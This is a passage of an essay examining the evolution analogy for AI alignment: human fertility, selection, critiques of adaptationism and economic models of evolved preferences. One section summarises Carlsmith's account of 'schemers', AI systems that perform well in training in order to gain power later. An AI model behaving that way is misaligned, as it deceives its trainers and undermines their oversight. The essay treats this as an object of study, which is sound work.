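Cannell accepts that individuals often fail to reproduce, but he thinks this is irrelevant because he measures success by the population of the species. There are more than ten thousand times as many humans as one would expect of a typical great ape. Evolution produced a powerful new kind of mind that greatly increased the number of copies of human genes, which Cannell calls a success of alignment. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that then died out.

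The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we would find none if no earlier species had got that far. Cannell's point about timing is better. He says people had forms of the condom at least 5,000 years ago and many premodern peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. If so, a sudden recent invention can't be the whole reason human behaviour diverged from fitness, contrary to what Yudkowsky suggests in *AGI Ruin*.

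The main objection in the comments is that Cannell uses the wrong score. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when the total falls, as it did when defectors displaced cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. One commenter accuses Cannell of taking an extreme outcome of a search and then claiming the search was for that outcome. Cannell replies that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

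The commenter seems right about what selection favours. But relative frequency can't be used to judge humans as a whole, because the shares of competing genes always add up to 100%. If every couple had fifty children, the average person's share of the gene pool would be the same as if every couple had two. So any claim that humans fail has to compare what individuals do with what they could have done.

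Cannell's measure has a different problem. Another commenter suggests judging a species by its total body mass, and observes that cattle would then rank above humans, because humans breed them for food. That ranking wouldn't show that cattle are good at pursuing fitness. The size of the human population is also poor evidence about human motives. In the demographic transition, death rates fell before birth rates did, so populations could grow even if nobody wanted more children than before.

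Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023) widens the measure much further. In Grace's broad sense, natural selection favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Humans may well spread to other galaxies and last for an extremely long time. Very few kinds of thing could do that, so it would be surprising if prehistoric urges got us there by accident. Grace grants that creatures obsessed with the survival of their species would do better, and that humans may yet destroy themselves.

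One reply to Grace is that this amounts to group selection, and that selection will favour individuals who gain on their neighbours even while they drive the group to extinction. Another commenter points out that surviving and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. A species that wanted only to make music would still have reason to stay alive and settle other planets. On this view, humans might do well at existing without caring about anything selection favoured, and an AI might do the same without caring about its training objective. The second reply seems to rule out using Grace's observation as grounds for optimism about AI, but it doesn't refute the observation itself.

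The answer therefore depends heavily on both the unit and the standard. Judging by the straight line in the Swedish data, people don't come close to the maximum, but the answer is milder if the standard is whether they reproduce enough to persist. Each child receives half of a parent's genes, so at 1.7 children per person, each gene leaves 0.85 copies on average, a loss of 15% per generation. At that rate, the decline would be serious but slow, with a population shrinking to about a fifth of its size over ten generations.

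The existence proof depends only on the modest findings that people do not value fitness as such and do not maximise it, but the forecast of disaster depends on a stronger claim. Soares argues that the best outcome by one standard is often an extreme one, which can be very different from the best outcome by another standard, so a tolerable mismatch between two goals can become much worse once a powerful agent pursues one of them without restraint. Today's birth rates do not test this argument, because no human has had such power.

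### Will selection close the gap?

Contraception became cheap and reliable only a few generations ago, so selection has had little time to act. If people differ for heritable reasons in how many children they have, the descendants of those who have more will make up a growing share of each generation. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* models this process and predicts that fertility in the developed world will climb back above replacement. The paper was premature in treating a rise in birth rates at the time as the start of this recovery, because rates in most rich countries have fallen again.

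A toy calculation shows why the idea is still reasonable over a longer period. Suppose 5% of a population have three children each, the other 95% have 1.6, and everyone has the same number of children as their parents did and has them only with someone from their own group. The first group then grows by half each generation, while the second shrinks by a fifth.

| Generation | Share with larger families | Average number of children | Population (start = 1) |
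|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16% | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 39% | 2.15 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 70% | 2.57 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 89% | 2.84 | 1.44 |

The population recovers after about two centuries. Real children resemble their parents much less closely and also pick up habits from everyone else. The weaker resemblance would slow the recovery, perhaps greatly. A commenter under Cannell's essay argues that any present selection is mostly among cultures, and that outsiders can influence even communities with strong beliefs about large families. If culture keeps pushing birth rates down faster than selection pushes them up, the gap may never close.

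Geneticists can measure some of the selection now under way with polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical associations between a trait and many DNA variants. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a score for education in 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. For each standard deviation higher on the score, women had 0.084 fewer children and men 0.054 fewer, and mothers had their first child about seven months later. An earlier study of about 20,000 Americans had also linked a higher score to having fewer children.

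An effect of this size changes the gene pool slowly. A mother passes on half of her genes, and women in the sample had 2.84 children on average, so their contribution to the change per generation is

(−0.084 ÷ 2) ÷ 2.84 ≈ −0.015 standard deviations.

After including fathers and accounting for the later births, Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score falls by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. They think the full genetic component could be falling two to three times as fast, since the score captures only part of it. Timing explains most of the effect. When they excluded children whose mothers were 21 or younger, the link between women's scores and their number of children disappeared.

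*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) studied 409,629 British people and found that 23 of 33 polygenic scores were associated with how many children people had relative to the average for their birth year. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health generally went with fewer children, chiefly among people with low incomes or little schooling. Among older parents, the direction reversed. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (2024) reports the same overall pattern for education.

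The pattern is not universal. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education acted in opposite directions in men and women. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* finds that, among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967, those who scored higher on tests taken for military service had more children.

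None of this is yet evidence that selection is producing people who care more about reproduction. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui considered whether their scores might reflect a stronger wish for children, but rejected the idea because it would not explain why the effects are weaker among people with more money and education. They describe selection on traits that affect schooling, work and the age at which people start a family. But the scores were not designed to measure the wish for children, so selection could be acting on that wish without showing up in them.

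In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting selection run for far longer. He describes three kinds of people who might come to dominate. Some might value inclusive fitness for its own sake. Others might value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without thinking about genes. Still others might have a long-term ambition, perhaps religious or political, and deliberately maximise their fitness because more descendants would give their cause more power.

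People in that last group correspond to what Carlsmith calls schemers, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. An observer who looked only at family sizes could not tell these people from people who loved fitness itself. Carlsmith thinks present-day humans most resemble the people who value something close to fitness, though pleasure and status are far looser proxies than a wish for as many children as possible. He has no firm view about which group would win, but he finds it plausible that ideological groups with long horizons would, since only a modest change is needed to turn ordinary human values into long-term ambitions. But people already value children and family lines, so selection might only need to strengthen those wishes.

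Carlsmith warns that the comparison with AI is loose, partly because selection shapes brains only through genomes. Culture complicates the human case further, and humans have no equivalent of an AI's chance to escape its training. He suggests that the analogy would be closer if selection acted directly on whole brains that already understood what it favoured. Even so, in two of his three futures, people have as many children as selection would favour but still do not value inclusive fitness for its own sake.

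## Which parts of the human story would critics of adaptationism dispute?

Writers who use the human case usually explain human motives by what those motives did for our ancestors. On this view, people like sugar because calories were scarce, want sex because sex led to children, and love their children because neglected children died. Such explanations are easy to invent and hard to test, and since the 1970s critics in biology and philosophy have argued that many of them are untested or wrong. This criticism matters for the evolution argument because a motive that arose by accident, or that people learned from each other, is poor evidence of what optimisation produces.

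### Spandrels and bluebirds

A trait is an adaptation if it exists because past selection favoured it for a particular effect, and adaptationism is the practice of explaining traits chiefly in this way. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979), the best-known attack on adaptationism, opens with St Mark's church in Venice. Its dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Any dome built on rounded arches has spandrels, but mosaic artists filled these so neatly that a visitor might think the architect had wanted triangles for the pictures. The biological equivalent is a by-product, a trait that accompanies an adaptation without selection having favoured the trait itself. Gould and Lewontin point out that even if blushing turned out to help people find mates, that would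 not explain why blood is red.

Gould and Lewontin accept that natural selection is the most important cause of evolution, but they object to the standards of evidence used to support adaptive explanations. Their best example is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning males attacked the model and, less fiercely, their own mates. Later they paid the model less attention and left their mates almost entirely alone. Barash reasoned that a male has to worry about rivals only until the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males had learned to recognise a dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid.

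Other researchers then repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, and the males never attacked their mates. The researchers did not doubt Barash's explanation, but proposed that replacement females might be scarcer in this species, so males had to be more tolerant. They called both results consistent with evolutionary theory. Both explanations were just-so stories, because each was fitted to a known outcome and not tested in any other way.

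*The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller, 1995) parodied the title of Gould and Lewontin's attack on adaptationism and criticised the attack as a piece of rhetoric. Gould and Lewontin had expected biologists to protest that they already accepted by-products and chance as possible explanations, and had answered that accepting an alternative in principle is different from testing it.

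### What would count as evidence about minds?

The problem is worse for motives than for bones, because minds leave no fossils. Evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms that selection shaped to solve ancestral problems. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued in 1999 that one prominent claim, about a mental mechanism for detecting cheats, lacked the evidence an evolutionary biologist would expect. David Buller's *Adapting Minds* (2005) re-examined well-known findings on jealousy and mate choice and argued that other explanations fit the data at least as well. Robert Richardson wrote in a 2007 book that a complete explanation would need evidence that selection took place, that the differences were heritable, and that one variant did better than another for a known reason, as well as information about the population's structure and what came before the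 trait. Researchers have very little of this for most human mental traits.

The philosopher Subrena Smith argues in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019) that the field cannot solve what she calls the matching problem. To explain a present-day behaviour, a psychologist has to identify the mental mechanism behind it, show that an ancestral mechanism had the same function, and show that the modern one has that function because it descends from the ancestral one. Resemblance between the two mechanisms is not enough, because similar experiences could produce similar minds in every generation without any specific inheritance. Reading, for example, is complex and useful and relies on consistent patterns in the brain, but writing is far too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for reading.

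Smith also objects to deducing mechanisms from the problems that ancestors faced. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), a summary for the website ProSocial World, she notes that "predator evasion" could be one problem or many smaller ones. The problem itself therefore doesn't determine how many mechanisms to look for.

*Is evolutionary psychology impossible*, a reply on the same site, defends the field and lists what evolutionary psychologists require of a proposed adaptation. Ancestors must have faced the problem it solves, solving that problem must have improved their fitness, people today must be able to solve exactly the same problem, and the ability must develop reliably in nearly everyone. Reading fails the last test because whole populations have lived without it. The reply's main answer to the matching problem uses Smith's own example of a good evolutionary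 explanation, the reflex that makes an animal blink when something touches its eye. Birds and all groups of mammals have this reflex, so it is reasonable to conclude that the common ancestors of humans and other mammals had it too. The same comparison works for a mental trait that humans share with their relatives.

This seems enough to show that "impossible" is too strong. But the defender concedes that traits unique to humans are harder cases. For example, specialists still disagree about whether selection favoured language itself or language grew out of other abilities. So an evolutionary explanation of a motive is safer when many other species share the motive, and safest when species that stopped needing it have also lost it.

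### The taste for sugar

Sweet taste meets that standard unusually well. Most mammals like sugar, which they detect with a receptor that depends on the gene *Tas1r2*. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and Li, Li and colleagues (2005), in *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, traced this to a broken copy of the gene. Cats live on meat and don't need to find sugar, which could explain why they lost the gene, but a single species could also have lost it by chance.

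Mammals have lost *Tas1r2* many times, however. *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* counts 17 independent losses on carnivorous branches of the mammal family tree, six on herbivorous branches and two on omnivorous ones. Of the 117 carnivorous mammal species analyzed, 63 lack the gene. Simulations showed that carnivores had lost it more often than chance would predict, and this held when the researchers excluded seals and whales, which may have lost taste genes because they moved to the sea. Birds as a group have also lost *Tas1r2*. But *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* cites the discovery that hummingbirds, which feed on nectar, now detect sugar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids.

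Sweet taste follows diet closely, which would be hard to explain if it were a mere by-product. Mutations damage genes in every lineage. Where animals rely on sugar, those with a broken copy of a sweet taste gene do worse, and the damage does not spread. In a meat-eater, a broken copy makes little difference and can spread through the whole species by chance. *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss* points out that the loss is not itself an adaptation. Cats did not benefit from losing sweet taste, so their case is evidence about selection only when compared with species that kept it.

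The six losses in herbivores show that diet does not explain everything. Sea lions and bottlenose dolphins have lost savoury taste as well as sweet, and *The loss of taste genes in cetaceans* connects this with their habit of swallowing food whole. The sweet receptor detects sugar, but the pleasure depends on the brain. Ice cream adds fat, cold and texture, and nobody has comparable evidence about our liking for the combination. Sucralose is a cleaner example of divergence because it activates the sweet receptor without providing sugar's calories.

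### Sexual desire and parental love

The case that mothers' love is an adaptation is similarly strong. Every mammal mother feeds her young on milk, and a newborn whose mother ignores it will usually die. Researchers have compared attachment and maternal care in humans and other primates, the kind of evidence the ProSocial World reply recommends. Sexual desire is at least as widespread. In most species an animal with no inclination to mate leaves no offspring, so only an extreme sceptic would treat the inclination as an accident.

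The support weakens as the claims become more specific. In most mammals, fathers do not care for their young, so comparison with other species gives little support to adaptive explanations of human fathers' love. Explanations of male jealousy, or of differences in what men and women look for in a partner, are even more open to dispute. The bluebird experiment shows how persuasive an explanation based on jealousy can be before anyone runs the obvious control.

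Calling these motives "proxies for reproduction" also obscures that some are more closely tied to it than others. Sex led to children only some of the time, even before contraception, but keeping a child alive is a large part of reproductive success. Parental love therefore fails to increase fitness mostly when people direct it at adopted children or pets.

The third motive, a wish to have children, is the least understood. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes a common view among evolutionary psychologists that human minds evolved to pursue sex and status, not a particular family size. Those motives could have been enough for our ancestors to reproduce successfully, provided they loved the children who arrived. Yet some people long for a baby, and *A data-driven approach* (Stulp, Top and colleagues, 2023), a study of what Dutch women want, cites evidence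 that spending time around small children can strengthen that longing. It may be an adaptation for having more children or a by-product of the tenderness people feel towards children already born. The evidence does not settle which it is, and Cannell's claim that humans have a deep drive to procreate depends partly on the answer.

### One ancestral environment

Popular accounts often place all of this on the African savannah, where selection supposedly adapted people to a single way of life that they have since left. Evolutionary psychologists call the conditions that shaped a trait its "environment of evolutionary adaptedness". Smith describes the field as committed to the view that the mind's architecture has stayed the same since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago.

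The claim that people left their ancestral environment is wrong if it means one place and time, even for the motives with the best evidence. Birds lost the sweet-taste receptor gene *Tas1r2* after their lineage split from other reptiles, so the gene is older than mammals, and Yudkowsky's picture of people tasting sugar fifty thousand years ago comes very late in its history. Selection also continued after the Pleistocene. For example, the ability of many adults to digest milk spread among herding peoples within roughly the last 10,000 years. Tooby and Cosmides define the relevant environment more carefully, as the statistical mixture of past conditions that selected a particular adaptation. On this definition, each adaptation has its own environment, so there is no single one for people to have left.

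The evolution argument needs only the careful version. A proxy misfires only if some condition that made it useful changes, and cheap sugar is such a change whatever else was happening in the Pleistocene. But the explanation has to identify the condition. In *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, Maung applies Smith's objection to theories that explain mental disorders as mismatches between evolved minds and modern life. Someone who calls a disorder a mismatch must first know which mechanism is involved and what it was for. The same applies to anyone who explains a modern human desire as a proxy that is no longer useful.

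### Why did birth rates fall?

Falling birth rates are the most important case of human divergence, but their cause is less certain than that of a sweet tooth. In 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder compared three kinds of evolutionary explanation: parents may be investing more in fewer children, evolved motives may no longer promote reproduction in new conditions, or people may be learning small-family norms from one another.

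On the parental-investment account, jobs that reward schooling make each child more expensive to raise well, so parents have fewer. The Swedish registers are a problem for this account because small families in them do not seem to gain descendants later. Supporters can answer that parents have evolved to care about status and their children's prospects. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes a version in which status and the survival of children went together for most of human history, so parents still respond to the old connection. This defends the account by making it partly one about mismatch.

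A simpler mismatch explanation is that people evolved to want sex, and contraceptives let them have it without having children. Colleran remarks that hardly anyone has developed this into a theory of the fertility decline. The explanation also fits the historical record poorly, because withdrawal, which requires no equipment, was important in many of the declines.

Norms explain the timing better. *Fertility and Modernity* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2021) shows that low fertility spread through Europe from France, where it was established before 1830, and arrived sooner in places whose languages were close to French. An earlier researcher paired 70 French-speaking villages in Belgium with Dutch-speaking neighbours in similar economic conditions. Fertility fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the pairs, and about twenty years earlier on average. Literacy does not explain the gap,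 at least between the cities of Liège and Bruges. In 1880 the literacy rate was 59% in French-speaking Liège and 61% in Dutch-speaking Bruges, but fertility began to fall in Liège in 1875 and in Bruges in 1905.

England's fertility decline began abruptly in 1877, the year the authorities prosecuted Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book that defended the right to limit one's family and gave basic advice on how to do it. Newspapers reported the trial widely. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, found that births also fell among people of British origin in Canada, the United States and South Africa, compared with neighbours of other origins who lived under the same laws and economic conditions. Within Britain, they compared places that gained a newspaper just before the trial with places that gained one just after the reporting had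 died down, and found that exposure to the news had a strong effect. The methods of contraception barely changed in this period, but more people came to think it acceptable to use them.

Studies of living people give more mixed results. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues surveyed 1,995 women in 22 communities in rural Poland for *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014). A woman whose education was one standard deviation higher than her neighbours' had 13% fewer children, and the same increase in the community's average education was associated with 18% fewer, regardless of her own education. The model predicted 1.6 children per woman in the most educated community and 3.25 in the least educated. Women with less schooling accounted for the difference between communities, as one would expect if they were adopting their neighbours' habits.

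Other results favour explanations based on people's own circumstances. Mary Shenk and colleagues compared economic, mortality and cultural models of fertility using interviews with 799 women in rural Bangladesh, and the economic models did best, according to *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most reliable* (2013). Stulp and colleagues had 758 Dutch women each report on 25 people they knew. The women's own characteristics predicted their attitudes to having children better than anything about their acquaintances did. *Women’s subsistence strategies predict fertility across cultures, but context matters* reports that involvement in markets was associated with much lower fertility, but income by itself had essentially no relationship with fertility.

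These findings are less contradictory than they look. A study of individual Dutch women may barely detect a norm that nearly all of them live under, while a comparison across a language border can reveal it. Economic pressure could also build for decades with little effect until small families become respectable. Beach and Hanlon suggest that this happened in Victorian England, and Spolaore and Wacziarg also treat economic incentives as necessary but insufficient. No single explanation is generally accepted, but an account in which people kept wanting sex while technology prevented births leaves out too much.

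### What the evolution argument loses

| Claim | Standing | Role in the evolution argument |
|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste is an adaptation for finding sugar | Well supported | Clearest example of a proxy |
| Sexual desire and mothers' love are adaptations | Well supported in outline | Further examples |
| The wish for children is an adaptation | Disputed | Affects how far human motives are from fitness |
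| New contraceptives caused the fall in birth rates | Disputed, and doubtful for the early declines | Supports Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden, late divergence |
| Selection fitted people to one ancestral environment | Wrong if taken literally | Unneeded, since a change in one relevant condition is enough |

The existence proof does not depend on any of these adaptive explanations. Even if every human motive were a spandrel, a by-product of selection for other traits, selection would still have built creatures that can understand inclusive fitness and do not value it. An engineer who wanted a system to pursue one goal would still have a problem if it pursued a different goal that arose as a by-product.

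The strong version is more vulnerable, because it treats humans as a sample of what intense optimisation for one objective produces. Selection clearly acted on sweet taste for a very long time, but it may have had much less influence on finer differences in what people want. Gould and Lewontin point out that a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of becoming established, so about 98 in 100 mutations with a 1% advantage disappear. They add that chance often outweighs selection when the advantage is no bigger than one divided by the population size. Geneticists commonly put the effective size of the ancestral human population at around 10,000, so selection would barely affect a mutation with an advantage of 0.01% per generation. A mutation that moved someone's desires slightly closer to fitness might have had no greater advantage than that. If so, human motives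 differ from fitness partly because selection acted weakly on the last few steps, and a process that could respond to smaller differences might produce motives closer to its objective.

Culture causes a separate problem for estimating the size of the divergence from birth rates. People with much the same evolved motives had large families in Bruges and smaller ones in Liège. That difference reflects what people had learned, and it could arise without any change in selection for fitness.

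A supporter of the strong version can reply that learning from others is itself an adaptation. Colleran describes how people copy those who are successful or respected, a habit that evolved because it usually served fitness. In modern societies, the most visible people have often put education or a career ahead of having children, so copying them leads to smaller families. On this view, culture is one more proxy that no longer matches what selection favoured, and the Belgian villages are an example. This is a good reply, but it makes the outcome depend on whom people copy. The same evolved habit kept families large among the Old Order Anabaptists, religious communities in the United States that live largely apart from their neighbours, while families elsewhere in the country shrank.

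## Why did selection give humans other motives instead of a desire for fitness?

A person who cared only about spreading their genes would still eat, court and look after children, because these usually help. The puzzle is why people want these things for their own sake, and keep wanting them when they no longer help. The evolution argument applies to AI only if whatever caused this in humans also operates when engineers train a model.

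### A goal nobody could think of

The simplest explanation is that our ancestors couldn't have wanted inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it. A mutation can make someone hungrier, but it can't strengthen a desire for something that no brain represents. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related "Prosaic" Approaches* sees this as a reason for optimism about AI. It argues that no compact change to the genome would have made people value genetic fitness, whereas current AI models already have some understanding of kindness, so training could in principle find that concept in a model and strengthen it as a motive.

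Genes may have trouble attaching rewards even to concepts that people do have. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* points out that genes could wire a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive at a predictable place in the brain. A concept that a child learns has no predictable location, so genes cannot easily attach a reward to it. *The heritability of human values* objects that, according to behaviour genetics, genes account for part of the difference between people's values. The two positions are compatible, since genes that alter the strength of simple rewards will also alter the values people build from them.

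### Too few children to learn from

An ancestor who wanted as many descendants as possible would still have had to work out which actions produced them, and the evidence was poor. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) cites an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. The effect of a particular nutrient on a pregnancy is even harder to notice, and nobody has enough pregnancies to find it by trial and error.

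*The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) calls this a small-sample problem. A later survey, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025), gives a simple example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has those probabilities reversed and averages 4/3. An individual who tries each option once, picks whichever did better and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time. An individual born with a preference for A never makes this mistake. The experimenters average 14/9 offspring, and those born preferring A average 15/9. The gap is small, but if the two types start out equally common, there will be only half as many experimenters as individuals born preferring A after ten generations.

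Economists compare selection to an owner who hires a manager. The owner can't watch the daily work, so the contract has to give the manager reasons to do it well. Selection is an owner only metaphorically, but the comparison helps distinguish two kinds of information. Some facts, such as that food helps, stayed true for thousands of generations, and inherited tastes can reflect them. Only the individual can learn other facts, such as where the food is today. An animal that likes food and decides for itself how to get it uses both kinds of information.

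### An animal that enjoys eating

*The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) surveys the large economic literature on evolved preferences in about ninety pages. The model most directly relevant to the evolution argument is by Samuelson and Swinkels, who ask why people want anything besides successful descendants.

One of their examples can be told as a story about food. An animal finds something to eat and either eats it or leaves it. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability *p*. A rival may be guarding the food, or the food may have spoiled, so *p* differs from one find to the next and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the animal leaves the food, it reproduces with probability *q*, which is always 1/3. The animal judges *p* correctly but knows nothing about *q*, so its guess at *q*, called *g*, is also equally likely to be anywhere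 between 0 and 1.

An animal that wants only offspring eats when *p*, its estimated chance of reproducing if it eats, is greater than *g*, its estimated chance if it doesn't. Another animal also enjoys eating, by an amount *y* on a scale where successful reproduction counts as 1, so it eats when *p* + *y* is greater than *g*. Suppose both animals correctly estimate *p* at 0.5 but put *g* at 0.7, when the true chance is one in three. The first animal leaves the food and has a one-in-three chance of reproducing. The second, with *y* at 1/3, eats and has a one-in-two chance.

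Enjoyment can also mislead, by making the animal eat when *p* is below 1/3. The best value of *y* balances the two mistakes. An animal is undecided when *p* + *y* = *g*. Since *g* cannot exceed 1, *p* in these undecided cases lies between 0 and 1 − *y*, and averages (1 − *y*)/2. For an animal that takes no pleasure in food, this average is 1/2, well above 1/3, so a push towards eating helps. The gains stop when (1 − *y*)/2 = 1/3, which gives *y* = 1/3. The animal's overall chance of reproducing is

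*q* + ∫₀¹ (*p* − *q*) · min(1, *p* + *y*) d*p*

where min(1, *p* + *y*) is the chance that it eats.

Now suppose food becomes plentiful, so that an animal that passes up a meal still has a 90% chance of reproducing. The table shows both animals in both environments, first with the blind guess about *q* and then with exact knowledge of it.

| | Food scarce, *q* guessed | Food scarce, *q* known | Food plentiful, *q* guessed | Food plentiful, *q* known |
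|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only offspring | 50.0% | 55.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| Also enjoys eating | 52.5% | 50.0% | 65.1% | 84.9% |

When food is scarce and the animals are ignorant, the one that enjoys eating does better, and its descendants take over. When food becomes plentiful, the same enjoyment leaves it 13 percentage points worse off. Exact knowledge only reduces the loss to under six points, because the animal still eats whenever *p* + 1/3 is above 0.9. The second column shows that an animal that enjoys eating does worse in its original environment after learning the truth about *q*. Its enjoyment was the right size to make up for its ignorance, so once it knows *q*, it eats everything it finds.

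Samuelson and Swinkels prove more generally that an agent that fully understands how the world works does best if it wants only descendants, while an agent that processes information imperfectly will almost always do better if it also has some liking for actions such as eating. The proof depends on requiring the brain to use a single rule for turning evidence into beliefs in every situation. Without that restriction, selection could have corrected the animal's belief about *q*, and no taste for food would have been necessary. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction by pointing out how much there would be to know. A couple of dozen pages can hold the basic grammar of a language, they write, but even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands. A slightly stronger liking for carrots lets a lineage benefit from vitamin A without anyone knowing what it is.

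This changes how we should see the second premise of the evolution argument. In the model, selection works perfectly and still produces an animal that wants something other than offspring. The gap between motive and fitness exists from the start and is useful until a change of environment makes it harmful to fitness.

### How strong a taste should be

In these models, the strength of a desire depends both on how much the matter affects fitness and on how badly the individual would judge it without the desire. For example, people can hold off blinking for only a few seconds, and Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is because nobody is likely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

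Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, put this into a formula. Let *s* be the best action according to ancestral experience and *t* the best action according to what the individual can see. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the truly best action, the individual should choose

λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*

where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience, and precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who wants offspring will choose this action if they also feel a dislike of departing from *s*, with strength λ/(1 − λ). If ancestral experience has an error variance of 1 and the individual's own information a variance of 4, then λ is 0.8 and the strength is 4. If the individual's variance falls to 0.25, the strength should be only 0.25. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in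 the Canadian Arctic. River crossings are the greater danger overall, but hikers worry more about polar bears. There is hardly ever a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inherited fear can settle the matter, while the sense of crossing a river depends on the river.

Temptation may have a similar origin. Many people find nuts on the table hard to resist but can easily leave them in the cupboard. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge hunting conditions fairly well but were bad at judging whether food would stay plentiful, since a famine could follow many good years. It would then have helped them to rely on their beliefs when deciding whether to hunt, but to find food within reach hard to refuse.

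Another cause lies in the reward itself. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) assume that happiness has upper and lower limits, because a brain has finitely many neurons, and that people can't detect very small differences in expected happiness. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, and differences of 0.01 or less are too small to notice. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit evenly, a forager can't distinguish two routes that differ by ten pieces. If today's routes all yield between 400 and 420 pieces, a scale covering only that range makes each piece worth 0.05. The best reward is therefore relative to what the person can currently expect, which changes with their own past results and how their neighbours are doing. People built this way would get used to success and envy their peers. This explains why satisfaction doesn't accumulate with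 fitness, but it explains little about which things people come to want.

All of these models were built to explain tastes that were already known, so they can be criticized as just-so stories. But they state their assumptions precisely, so we can check whether each one holds elsewhere.

### Why not grandchildren?

Hunter-gatherers had no concept of a gene, but they knew what a grandchild was. The number of surviving grandchildren is a far better proxy for fitness than sugar or sex. If people lacked a desire for fitness only because their ancestors had no concept of genes, selection should have given them an overwhelming desire for grandchildren. Many people would like a few grandchildren, but hardly anyone thinks a hundred would be better than four. On an ordinary day, comfort, curiosity and status have more influence on what people do.

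This objection seems right, and it shows that having a concept is only the first of several conditions that all had to hold for selection to strengthen a desire for grandchildren. People would also have had to sometimes make plans with grandchildren in mind and carry them out, and those plans would have had to work better than following ordinary desires. People would also have had to differ, for genetic reasons, in how much the thought of grandchildren motivated them.

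The requirement that the plans worked better looks the most doubtful. Grandchildren arrive decades after most of the choices that lead to them. Someone who valued friendship only for the sake of grandchildren would have had to work out that friends in the group would one day help feed a daughter's baby, and to remember this during every quarrel. Someone who liked their friends for their own sake would have done as well or better with much less thought. Friedman, in *Economics and Evolutionary Psychology*, gives two other reasons why people lack a more direct drive to reproduce: an organism as complicated as a human is hard to program so precisely, and the developments that made the direct approach so much better are recent.

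Robson adds that the brain's reward centres lie in evolutionarily ancient structures, while the frontal lobes, which do much of the planning, expanded later. On this account, if hunger and lust were already working well when long-range planning appeared, selection could improve them through small adjustments instead of replacing them with a single new goal.

Limited foresight also explains why an agent would need intermediate goals. Robson illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could examine only a limited number of moves ahead. It therefore scored pieces and features of the position by how much they had contributed to winning in many complete games. But limited foresight doesn't explain why people still pursue intermediate goals when they can see further ahead. A chess program that finds a forced checkmate will sacrifice its queen to get it, because it relies on the scores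 only when its search can't reach the end of the game. People often eat a dessert even when they know it will do them no good. Some other cause, such as the order in which the parts evolved, has to explain why their intermediate goals persist.

Social life may also help explain why humans evolved other motives. Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews three decades of models in which inherited preferences affect how individuals treat one another, and so how well they reproduce. A visible preference can be useful as a commitment, since a person known to take revenge even at great harm to themselves will be attacked less often. But the lecture notes *Recent Developments in Evolution* point out that an individual who displayed this preference without having it would get the same protection without the harm of carrying out revenge, so selection should favour mimics.

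### Do these causes apply to a language model?

The lack of a concept of fitness is the cause that applies least to AI systems. A language model can read a description of its training objective, and it has usually read a great deal about how people train such systems. But the description may be inexact. When developers train a model on human ratings, the score often comes from a second network that predicts those ratings, and no short sentence captures everything that network rewards. A model that understands "be helpful" very well can therefore still be wrong about what earns the highest score.

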